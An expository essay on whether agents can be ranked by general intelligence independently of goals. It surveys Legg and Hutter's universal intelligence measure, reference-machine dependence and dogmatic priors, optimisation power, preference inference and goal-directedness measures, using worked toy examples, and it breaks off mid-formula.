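# Whether general intelligence can be ranked independently of goals and contexts

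## What it would mean to rank agents by intelligence

Psychologists and computer scientists use the word intelligence for a general capacity to reason, learn and solve problems, and they mostly treat it as a matter of degree. People compare the intelligence of different people, and now also compare computer programs with each other and with people. Ranking agents by intelligence means ordering them from less to more intelligent. Researchers disagree about whether such an order depends only on the agents, or also on what they should achieve, in what surroundings and with what resources. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a widely used definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Much of the disagreement starts with which goals and environments to include, which the definition leaves open.

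Whether agents can be ranked by intelligence matters for two common kinds of claim about AI. The first kind describes AI systems as smarter than humans. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recall that researchers used to call a system superhuman at something in particular, such as Go or poker, and that attention has since moved to systems that would outperform people at a vast range of tasks. Go players can be compared by playing a match, but there is no agreed test for all tasks at once. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that many people expect drastic change once AI surpasses human intelligence, yet no one can explain how wide the gap is now. The second kind is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. This presupposes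 a scale on which two agents with quite different goals can be equally intelligent. If no such scale exists, or if it exists only relative to some chosen tasks, both kinds of claim need rewording before anyone can judge whether they are true.

### Agents, environments and objectives

Most of the vocabulary used here comes from a coin game described by Legg and Hutter. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will come up heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

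The player is the *agent*, a system that receives observations (the fallen coins) and chooses actions (the guesses). The coins, and whoever tosses them and pays out, make up the *environment*, which returns a new observation after each action and, in the formal models, a number called a reward (in this game a dollar or nothing). A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history of the game so far, such as "always guess one" or "guess one for twenty rounds, then switch to whichever number has come up most often". The mathematics treats an agent as identical to its policy, so it makes no difference whether a program or a person produces the guesses.

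An *objective* is a goal made precise as a rule for which outcomes are better and by how much. In the coin game, the obvious objective is the amount of money won, but players can have others, such as a parent who wants to lose to a small child.

With two fair coins, "always guess one" wins half the rounds and "always guess two" wins a quarter. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 percent, so "always guess two" wins more than four times as often as "always guess one". The ranking reverses even though the policies and the objective are the same, because the coins are different.

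The coins are part of the *context*, which covers the environments an agent faces, its budget, and the scorer's tolerance for risk. Budget includes time, and changing the time alone can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer draws level at round 640, and by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter write that the choice of the better agent depends on how one values reward soon against reward later. Alexander (2019) proves theorems about comparisons between agents in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, and concludes that where environments can take reward away as well as give it, the ranking ought to depend on how risk-averse the person comparing the agents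 is.

### Classifying, comparing and measuring

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) sorted concepts into three kinds. A classifying concept puts things into classes, as when people call a bath warm or cold. A comparing concept relates one thing to another, as when people call one bath warmer than another. A measuring concept attaches a number, such as a temperature of 25 degrees. According to Österblom's *Broadening Explication* (2025), a study of Carnap's method, Carnap thought measuring concepts the most effective for science and listed I.Q. among them, alongside length, mass and price. Chen adds that "intelligent or not" classifies and "more intelligent" compares, while IQ measures.

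Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one explication, and he judged the replacement by its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that no replacement can be the correct one, and that several can exist side by side for different purposes. People may even come to trust a good replacement over judgements based on the original concept. Someone who enters the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside, may insist that it was warmer the second time, but if the thermometer disagrees, people now believe the thermometer. So a measure of intelligence would not be wrong just because it contradicted a few everyday judgements about who is cleverer. But people would need good reason to trust it as they trust temperature, which became trusted because it appears in a great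 many physical laws. Carnap knew of cases in psychology, which Chen cites, where researchers defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that because agents can be more or less intelligent, a measure that can sort them is more natural than a definition that divides them into intelligent and unintelligent at an arbitrary threshold. The objection to thresholds is a good one, but Hutter moves rather quickly from comparing to measuring. If a property comes in degrees, it follows only that one thing can have more of it than another. The Mohs scale, for example, orders minerals by which ones scratch which, without showing how much harder one is than the next. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called this an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as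 Celsius, differences are also meaningful. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on this kind of scale. Anyone who says that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person is therefore assuming a ratio scale, and anyone who says that the gap is closing is assuming something close to an interval scale.

In a *total order*, any two agents either tie or one ranks higher. A *partial order* leaves some pairs uncompared. A numerical score always produces a total order, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But a ranking does not determine the scores. If all one knows is that A ranks above B and B above C, the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 fit equally well.

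Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that every comparative in ordinary language orders any two things it applies to. Many philosophers, especially ethicists, reject this view. If it is correct, one of any two agents is at least as intelligent as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss adjectives such as "healthy" that rest on several dimensions. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on heart, muscles and freedom from disease, and on how these combine. They argue that there is often more than one admissible way to combine the dimensions, which makes the comparative vague. "Intelligent" seems to be an adjective of this kind. Even if the meaning of "more intelligent" guaranteed a total order, that would be little help to someone comparing two actual systems, who would still have to decide how to combine the dimensions.

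### Three agents on three tasks

A made-up example illustrates these distinctions. Agents A, B and C each attempt three tasks many times. The first three columns of numbers give the share of attempts that succeed, and the last two give weighted averages of these shares under two sets of weights.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
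| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

C ranks last however the tasks are weighted, because both A and B do better than C on every task, A by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and B by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one, so A and B both dominate C. Dominitz and Manski define the same relation for a person choosing between actions without knowing the state of the world, and they report near-consensus that such a person should discard dominated actions, provided that identifying them requires no resources.

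Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better at task 1 and B is better at tasks 2 and 3. Dominance alone therefore gives only a partial order, in which A and B both rank above C but neither ranks above the other. To rank A and B by average score, somebody has to supply a *task distribution*, a set of tasks with a weight on each. An agent's expected score is then the sum of its success rates, each multiplied by the weight of its task. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start from this formula when they define the generality of an AI model. With equal weights, B beats A by 0.60 to 0.53. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A beats B by 0.68 to 0.60. If tasks 2 and 3 split the remaining weight equally, A leads when task 1 has more than 5/11 of the total weight, about 0.45.

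At exactly that weight, both agents average 0.60, so a score would rank them as equals even though A is a specialist and B performs evenly. Dhar and colleagues object to relying on the mean alone for a similar reason. Two models may have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and someone who knows just the average cannot predict how either will perform when the mix of tasks changes.

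One can also rank A and B without weights, and Dominitz and Manski describe two rules for doing so. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied, ranks agents by their worst result: 0.6 for B, 0.2 for A and 0.1 for C. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested because he found Wald's rule too pessimistic, ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best result available. The best results in the table are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so the largest shortfall is 0.3 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for C. Both rules give the order B, A, C. But adopting either rule is as much a choice as picking weights, and an employer who needs only task 1 done has no reason to adopt either. Dominitz and Manski explain that decision theorists take the decision maker's preferences as given and do not count any of these rules as more intelligent than the rest. Dominitz and Manski also quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who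 wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

### Three meanings of "independent of goals"

People who say that intelligence does not depend on goals may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the order is *the same for every objective*. For fixed behaviour, this is false whenever some objective ranks one course of play above another, because reversing that objective, so that every gain counts as a loss, also reverses the order. With fair coins, the parent who wants to lose should prefer "always guess two" to "always guess one". Even C's last place in the table depends on someone wanting the tasks to succeed.

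There are two ways to rescue the claim. One is to consider only objectives with the same standard for doing better at each task, in which case the ranking that holds under all of them is dominance. The other is to let the agent learn the objective. Legg and Hutter do this by including the reward among the things the agent perceives, so that a capable agent can learn to lose when losing is rewarded. The claim then becomes that one agent does better than another whatever goal they are given, which could be true of some pairs but is not true of A and B if the three tasks are read as three goals.

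A weaker claim is that the order holds *on average over objectives*. This does rank A and B, but it brings back the problem of weights, since the average needs a weight on each objective. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an order of this kind, in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, averaged over possible environments, is at least as high. Hutter describes the relation as free of parameters and of specific assumptions about the environment, except for how far ahead reward counts. Such an average is most useful to people who do not yet know what they will want from an agent, since those who do can compare agents on that objective directly.

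Or the claim may be that *each agent brings its own goal*, so nobody has to impose one. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", which for one person means good grades and for another becoming a very good basketball player or musician. This definition suits people, whose goals differ. But an agent can rank higher by wanting easier things. Suppose A cares only about task 3 and C only about task 1. Then A scores 0.2 and C scores 0.5, so C outranks A even though A does better at every task.

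### Five positions

Legg and Hutter hold that a single universal score can rank all agents. The score adds up an agent's expected reward over every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Those who follow Sternberg's definition would score each agent by how well it reaches its own goals. Other researchers put less weight on goals reached and rank agents by how efficiently they learn or how broad a range of tasks they can handle. A more sceptical view is that no ranking exists until somebody has chosen a set of problems, because people always measure intelligence "with a particular yardstick for particular purposes" (Bruiger, 2021, *What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*). The last position compares agents in pairs without scoring them, either by treating environments as voters, as Alexander proposes, or by dominance alone, which leaves A and B unranked.

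## Universal intelligence, a single score over all environments

The argument for ranking every agent by a single number starts from how people have defined intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Most describe intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with its surroundings, relate it to success at some goal, and include the ability to adapt when goals or surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combine these features by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They think some definitions are more concise, precise and general than others, but that none is objectively the correct one.

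Many of the 70 definitions name particular capacities, such as planning or abstract thought. *Universal Intelligence* treats intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including ones that humans lack. Its definition ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Since only results count, the same definition can cover a fly, a chess program and a person.

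### Building the formula

To score agents on many goals, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal without assuming that it understands language. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. They took their solution from animal training. The agent's only fixed aim is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns the reward differs between environments. For example, chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments. A sum over all environments is therefore also a sum over goals, and the score is neutral between goals in this sense, although each environment must still be given a weight.

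The *value* of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. Over unlimited time, this total could be infinite. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per round. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such factor, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a parameter, so they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these environments give rewards early and others late, so how much the score favors quick agents over patient ones depends on how the environments are weighted.

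Within that limit, the score covers every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This includes coin tosses, because a program can calculate the chance of heads even though it cannot predict the toss. All known laws of physics fall within this class.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. They base this choice on how people guess. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. Marking 10 as correct, as intelligence tests do, relies on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make similar guesses, and if simple environments carry more weight, agents that follow this principle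 will tend to score better.

The measure of simplicity is description length, or *Kolmogorov complexity*. K(μ) is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes μ on a universal computer chosen in advance, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, a loop that prints zero, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each additional bit halves it. This is also the probability of producing that shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

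A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing is optimal there. The weight depends on the length of the description of the whole environment, regardless of how easy the rewards are to get.

The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

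where the sum runs over all the environments μ just described. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and the score lies between 0 and 1.

### Which agents score high

Legg and Hutter can rank simple agents without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random misses every regularity and scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations does better in almost every environment. A longer memory improves it further, and so does looking two rewards ahead. They illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down in the next round. Climbing and sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the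 bottom.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess against Garry Kasparov, ranks below the simple table-keeper because it is superb in one environment with a small weight and useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as high as people.

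AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how probable it made that history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. AIXI ranks first because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the score uses, so its rank is little evidence of whether those weights are right.

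There is still a good case for the score. Υ does not depend on who else takes the test, whereas an IQ ranks a person against other people, which would be of little use for machines that may differ by orders of magnitude and improve every year. Nobody picks the test questions, so the score does not favour vocabulary over spatial puzzles, or humans over octopuses. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so it would be very useful whether or not anyone called it intelligent. If the weights were beyond dispute, the score would be about the best summary for a buyer who did not know what the agent would have to do.

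More recent work still uses the score as a reference point. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes all intelligence as generating new items from given ones, and presents Legg and Hutter's version as the special case in which the items are courses of action and the environment's reward measures how close they come to the best possible. But this construction starts from a particular environment, so it doesn't address the difficulty with the universal score, which is how it combines environments.

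### A and B on two machines

Agents A and B from the opening table show where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the three tasks are the only environments, and an agent's success rate on each task is its value there. If the shortest programs for tasks 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 2 and 3 bits on one reference machine, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60. If the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits on another machine, the weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

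| Agent | Description lengths 1, 2, 3 | Description lengths 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.21 |

A scores higher than B on the first machine and lower on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes. C scores lowest on both machines, and would under any weighting of the tasks.

Changing the universal machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. One universal machine can run another's programs once it has a translating program, so a switch changes description lengths by at most the length of a translator. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but the universal score depends mostly on short programs. Alexander notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the rest almost completely determines its score. In the table, a change of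 at most two bits reversed the order.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the definition needs an explicit restriction on machines. For any environment, such as chess, Hibbard builds a machine on which the single digit 1 is a complete program for chess and every program for anything else begins with a long row of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of all other environments can be made arbitrarily small. An agent's score on this machine is half its value at chess plus a negligible remainder, so Deep Blue would rank near the top.

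### What Leike and Hutter proved

The most damaging results came from Hutter himself, working with Jan Leike. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much a change of machine can alter an agent's score, even AIXI's. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a *prior*, the weights given to environments before any evidence comes in. AIXI uses a prior to choose its actions, and calculating its score also requires one.

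Leike and Hutter's main tool is the *dogmatic prior*. It is built around any computable policy, however foolish, which is called the dogma. One environment behaves like the ordinary weighted blend of all environments while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary blend a weight of only ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some positive weight, so this counts as a universal prior.

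An AIXI with this prior is almost certain that disobedience leads to hell. When ε is 0.01, it assigns about 99 percent probability to the threat, so departing from the dogma can be worth at most 0.0099. It therefore obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than 0.01. Experience cannot correct this belief, because the threatening environment and the ordinary blend look the same to an agent that never disobeys. In an example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI predicts a sequence of zeros and ones while following a dogma that gets every third digit right. It would keep getting one digit in three right, while random guessing gets half of them right.

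Three corollaries about the intelligence score follow.

Corollary 13 keeps the measuring machine fixed and changes AIXI's machine. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, because a program can store the first actions of the worst possible policy in a table, and later rewards have little effect on the score. If AIXI's machine makes that policy its dogma, AIXI also scores very close to the minimum.

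Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. It puts nearly all the weight on one environment, constructed so that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1.

Corollary 15 shows that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which the policy scores almost as high as any agent can. On this machine, the measure uses the dogmatic prior for that policy. The AIXI built on the same machine has the top score, and it follows the policy for as long as rewards matter much, so the policy scores nearly the same.

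Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. They also prove that no policy dominates another over all computable environments, so no pair can be ranked as clearly as A and C when every environment counts. Combined with Hibbard's construction, this means that if two agents differ in value anywhere, the score can place them in either order unless the choice of machine is restricted. Each agent is strictly better in some environment, and a machine that gives that environment half the weight will put that agent ahead.

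*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions one possible defence, which is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Very powerful agents such as AIXI should then do well on any machine. Practice ought to help an ordinary AIXI with the trap in Corollary 14, because it can learn from its one bad opening move. It would do little for a dogmatic AIXI, which tries nothing new during practice as long as following the dogma earns enough reward. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to this lack of exploration. They report that an agent with an added drive to explore can escape its prior, but only by trying things it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

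### The search for a natural machine

All these machines are contrived, so the obvious reply is to allow only natural ones. That requires a way to tell natural machines from contrived ones.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a clear example of the difference. A coin is tossed a million times and the results are recorded as a string. On an ordinary machine, the chance that a random program will print exactly this string is about 2 to the power −1,000,000. A second machine, built for this string, prints it when the program is a single 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary program that follows an initial 1. On this machine the chance is above one half. The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the second.

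That suggests a rule that any two acceptable machines must be able to imitate each other using short translating programs. The rule would exclude Müller's odd machine and another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, on which every policy gets the same score for an agent with a finite lifetime, because the known translation for that construction needs one bit for every round of the agent's life.

The rule works less well against dogma. According to Leike and Hutter, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translator has to describe the ordinary machine, the dogma and ε. If the dogma is as simple as "do nothing", this translator is little longer than the one the ordinary machine needs to imitate itself, so a length limit loose enough to admit many machines may also admit the dogmatic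 one. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that "short" means short on some machine, which somebody still has to choose.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using a random walk, in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. Machines that are hard to imitate should turn up rarely, and the long-run share of time the walk spends at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. But no stable long-run shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always turns into the next, so the walk can move along the chain and never return.

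The deeper reason for the failure is what Müller describes as renaming. Swapping the outputs of all machines by a fixed computable rule, such as exchanging every 0 and 1, doesn't change the pattern of which machine imitates which, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer one labelling over another. Physicists have the same freedom when they encode the state of a gas as a string, since they can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Müller did find restricted sets of machines for which the walk settles down, but relabelling such a set gives another that could equally be called the natural one. The theorem covers only this method. The further conclusion, that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, rests on the renaming argument, which is persuasive because anyone proposing another method would have to explain why one labelling is better.

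A more modest approach is to require the machine to have particular properties. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) lets rewards range from −1 to 1 and requires every environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which all rewards change sign. Any machine can be adapted to meet this condition by starting each program with a keyword that specifies whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains by luck in the original environment, so an agent can't get a high score by doing nothing. The condition also fits the idea of neutrality between goals, since every goal counts exactly as much as its opposite.

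Under this condition, an agent that reliably collects punishments has a negative score. Such an agent is not necessarily unintelligent, because getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every one right. Alexander and Hutter regard the score as a valid measure of performance, and its absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction.

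Requiring symmetry still leaves many machines to choose from, including ones that put most of the weight on chess and its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter suggest this might be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence and a suitable machine could measure each. That is a sensible use of the formula, but it means giving up the claim to a single ranking. Hibbard also proposes choosing deliberately, by describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, which favours worlds like the physical one. Upper and lower limits on program length would leave a finite number of environments, and long programs could then carry more weight than short ones. Hibbard sees some merit in this, because the programs serve as questions and longer ones are harder.

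Universal intelligence gives a family of scores, one for each reference machine, rather than a single one. Each score puts agents in a total order without reference to any particular goal, and anyone with a reason to prefer a certain machine can use its score. But the ranking depends on the choice of machine, just as the ranking in the opening table depends on the choice of weights.

### What happened when Legg and Veness ran it

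The formula cannot be computed exactly, but it can be estimated by sampling. Legg and Veness generate random programs to serve as environments, let the agent interact with each one for a fixed number of rounds, and average the rewards. They do not need to calculate K, because random generation already produces short programs more often. The average is the agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

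Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for random numbers. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. One bit at the start of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but even in this simple language, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness once the programs reached 30 symbols.

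Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the slowest. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents scored in the order they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks the average reward of each action, then by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action earns the most reward in each situation. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. Its score rose steadily with more planning time, but letting it consider more of its history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it delivered observations and rewards.

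This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence on how much the choice of reference machine matters. Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine and small variations of it, and they say that others need testing. Their agents were also easy to rank. One acts at random and learns nothing, while the other five are general learners, some of them direct extensions of others, so many different weightings would probably give a similar order. Pairs like A and B, or a person and a learning algorithm, are harder to rank. On a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small environments with random patterns, people did no better than basic Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

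Even the order of the six agents depended partly on the length of the run. In shorter runs all the learners scored lower, and most kept their rank, but MC-AIXI fell. It builds a more complex model of its environment than the others and seems to need longer to learn it. Legg and Veness's first attempts to modify it to score as well in short runs failed.

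## Scoring each agent by its own goals

Judging each agent by its own goal removes the need for a common set of tasks, but it can reward agents for wanting easy things. For example, C wanted only task 1 and outranked A, which wanted only task 3. The obvious remedy is to give more credit for reaching harder goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed doing this by estimating how likely chance alone is to produce an equally good result.

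### Optimisation power

The measure requires the agent's preference ordering over outcomes and a way to say how large any group of outcomes is. If the number of outcomes is finite, counting them is enough. One takes the outcome the agent reached, finds the share of all outcomes that the agent likes at least as much, and converts that share to bits:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

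Halving the share adds one bit. The second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, which is 2 bits. The best gives 3 bits and the worst gives 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

Suppose a taxi driver can turn left or right at each of ten junctions, and the 1,024 possible routes all end in different places, one of them the airport. If the driver wants to reach the airport and does, the driver has achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits, one for each junction. A passenger who doesn't know the town can't predict the turns but can predict that the taxi will reach the airport. According to Yudkowsky, in cases like this, explaining a system by its goal works better than explaining it mechanically.

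The bits also measure how surprising the result would be to someone who thought nobody was steering. They add up over independent tasks, so an agent that scores 2 bits on one task and 3 on another scores 5 in total.

This can put A back above C. Suppose an agent acting at random would succeed at task 3 once in 1,024 attempts and at task 1 half the time. A success then scores 10 bits for A and 1 bit for C, and a failure scores zero. A succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and averages 2 bits, while C succeeds in half and averages 0.5 bits.

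### Splitting outcomes and choosing a baseline

The number of bits depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose the airport has 1,024 parking spaces and the driver does not care which one to use. If each space counts as an outcome and every other destination counts as one, there are 2,047 outcomes, and 1,024 of them are equally good. The same drive is now worth about 1 bit. If the airport instead counts as one outcome and each of the other 1,023 destinations is split into 1,024, the drive is worth about 20 bits.

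Using probabilities instead of counts avoids this problem, because splitting an outcome into parts doesn't change its total probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does this by assuming a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The optimisation power of an outcome is −log₂ of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good.

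The scores now depend heavily on the default. If the default is a driver who turns at random, reaching the airport is worth 10 bits. If it is a driver who follows the road signs and has a 90 percent chance of getting each turn right, the driver arrives about 35 percent of the time, and reaching the airport is worth only 1.5 bits. The comparison between A and C is just as sensitive to the default. If the probability of succeeding by chance is one in eight on both tasks, a success is worth 3 bits to either agent, and C again leads A by 1.5 to 0.6.

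Yudkowsky points out that people tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it, and this was one reason many people in 2008 thought AI had made no progress. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought finding the right default was almost the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default that reflects this already contains most of what we want to know about difficulty.

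Optimisation power also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 9 and 10 to the agent. If the agent guarantees the middle outcome, it scores 0.58 bits. If it tosses a coin between the best and the worst, it scores 0.79 bits on average, even though the average value of the outcome is 5 instead of 9. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that accounts for these values by measuring them from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make that score arbitrarily low.

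### Working out what an agent wants

So far the agent's goal has been known. Yudkowsky asks what to do when it isn't, using the example of 30 coin tosses. Any particular sequence of results has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so if a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to a mind only if describing the goal and the mind's ability takes fewer bits than it saves in describing what happens. With random tosses it saves nothing, because describing the goal takes as many bits as listing the results.

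In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used a similar idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes, rather than a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. They start from even odds and compare how well each kind of description predicts what the system does. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning can be described very briefly.

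They tested the method on an object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons, which served as the possible goals. Some paths fitted a device better, and others fitted an agent better. An object that occasionally switched goals could still count as an agent. But the probability measures only whether a goal is a good explanation, not how capable the agent is. The method also needed a list of possible goals.

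Without such a list, some goal can always be found that fits an agent's behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that for every deterministic policy there is a combination of goal and beliefs for which it is the only optimal policy. For example, the system might believe that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works similarly. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, but their framework cannot rank it below a more natural one.

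Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. They explain behaviour by combining a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, with a planner, which turns those wants into a policy. Any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward. Such an explanation can also be about as simple as any other, because every correct explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy.

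Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity. So the driver who reaches the airport may want to be there and navigate well, or may want above all to avoid it and get every turn wrong. The driver scores 10 bits under the first explanation and 0 under the second. Watching more trips can't show which is right, since the reversed explanation will fit those too. People would still reject the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone.

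### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a goal helps to predict what a system does. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Someone who ignores the goal can do no better than give each direction a probability of 50 percent.

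To make predictions from the goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that is exactly that successful. This way they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of skill. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies predicts the real behaviour best:

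MEG = the highest expected value of Σ [log p(action) − log(1/number of possible actions)],

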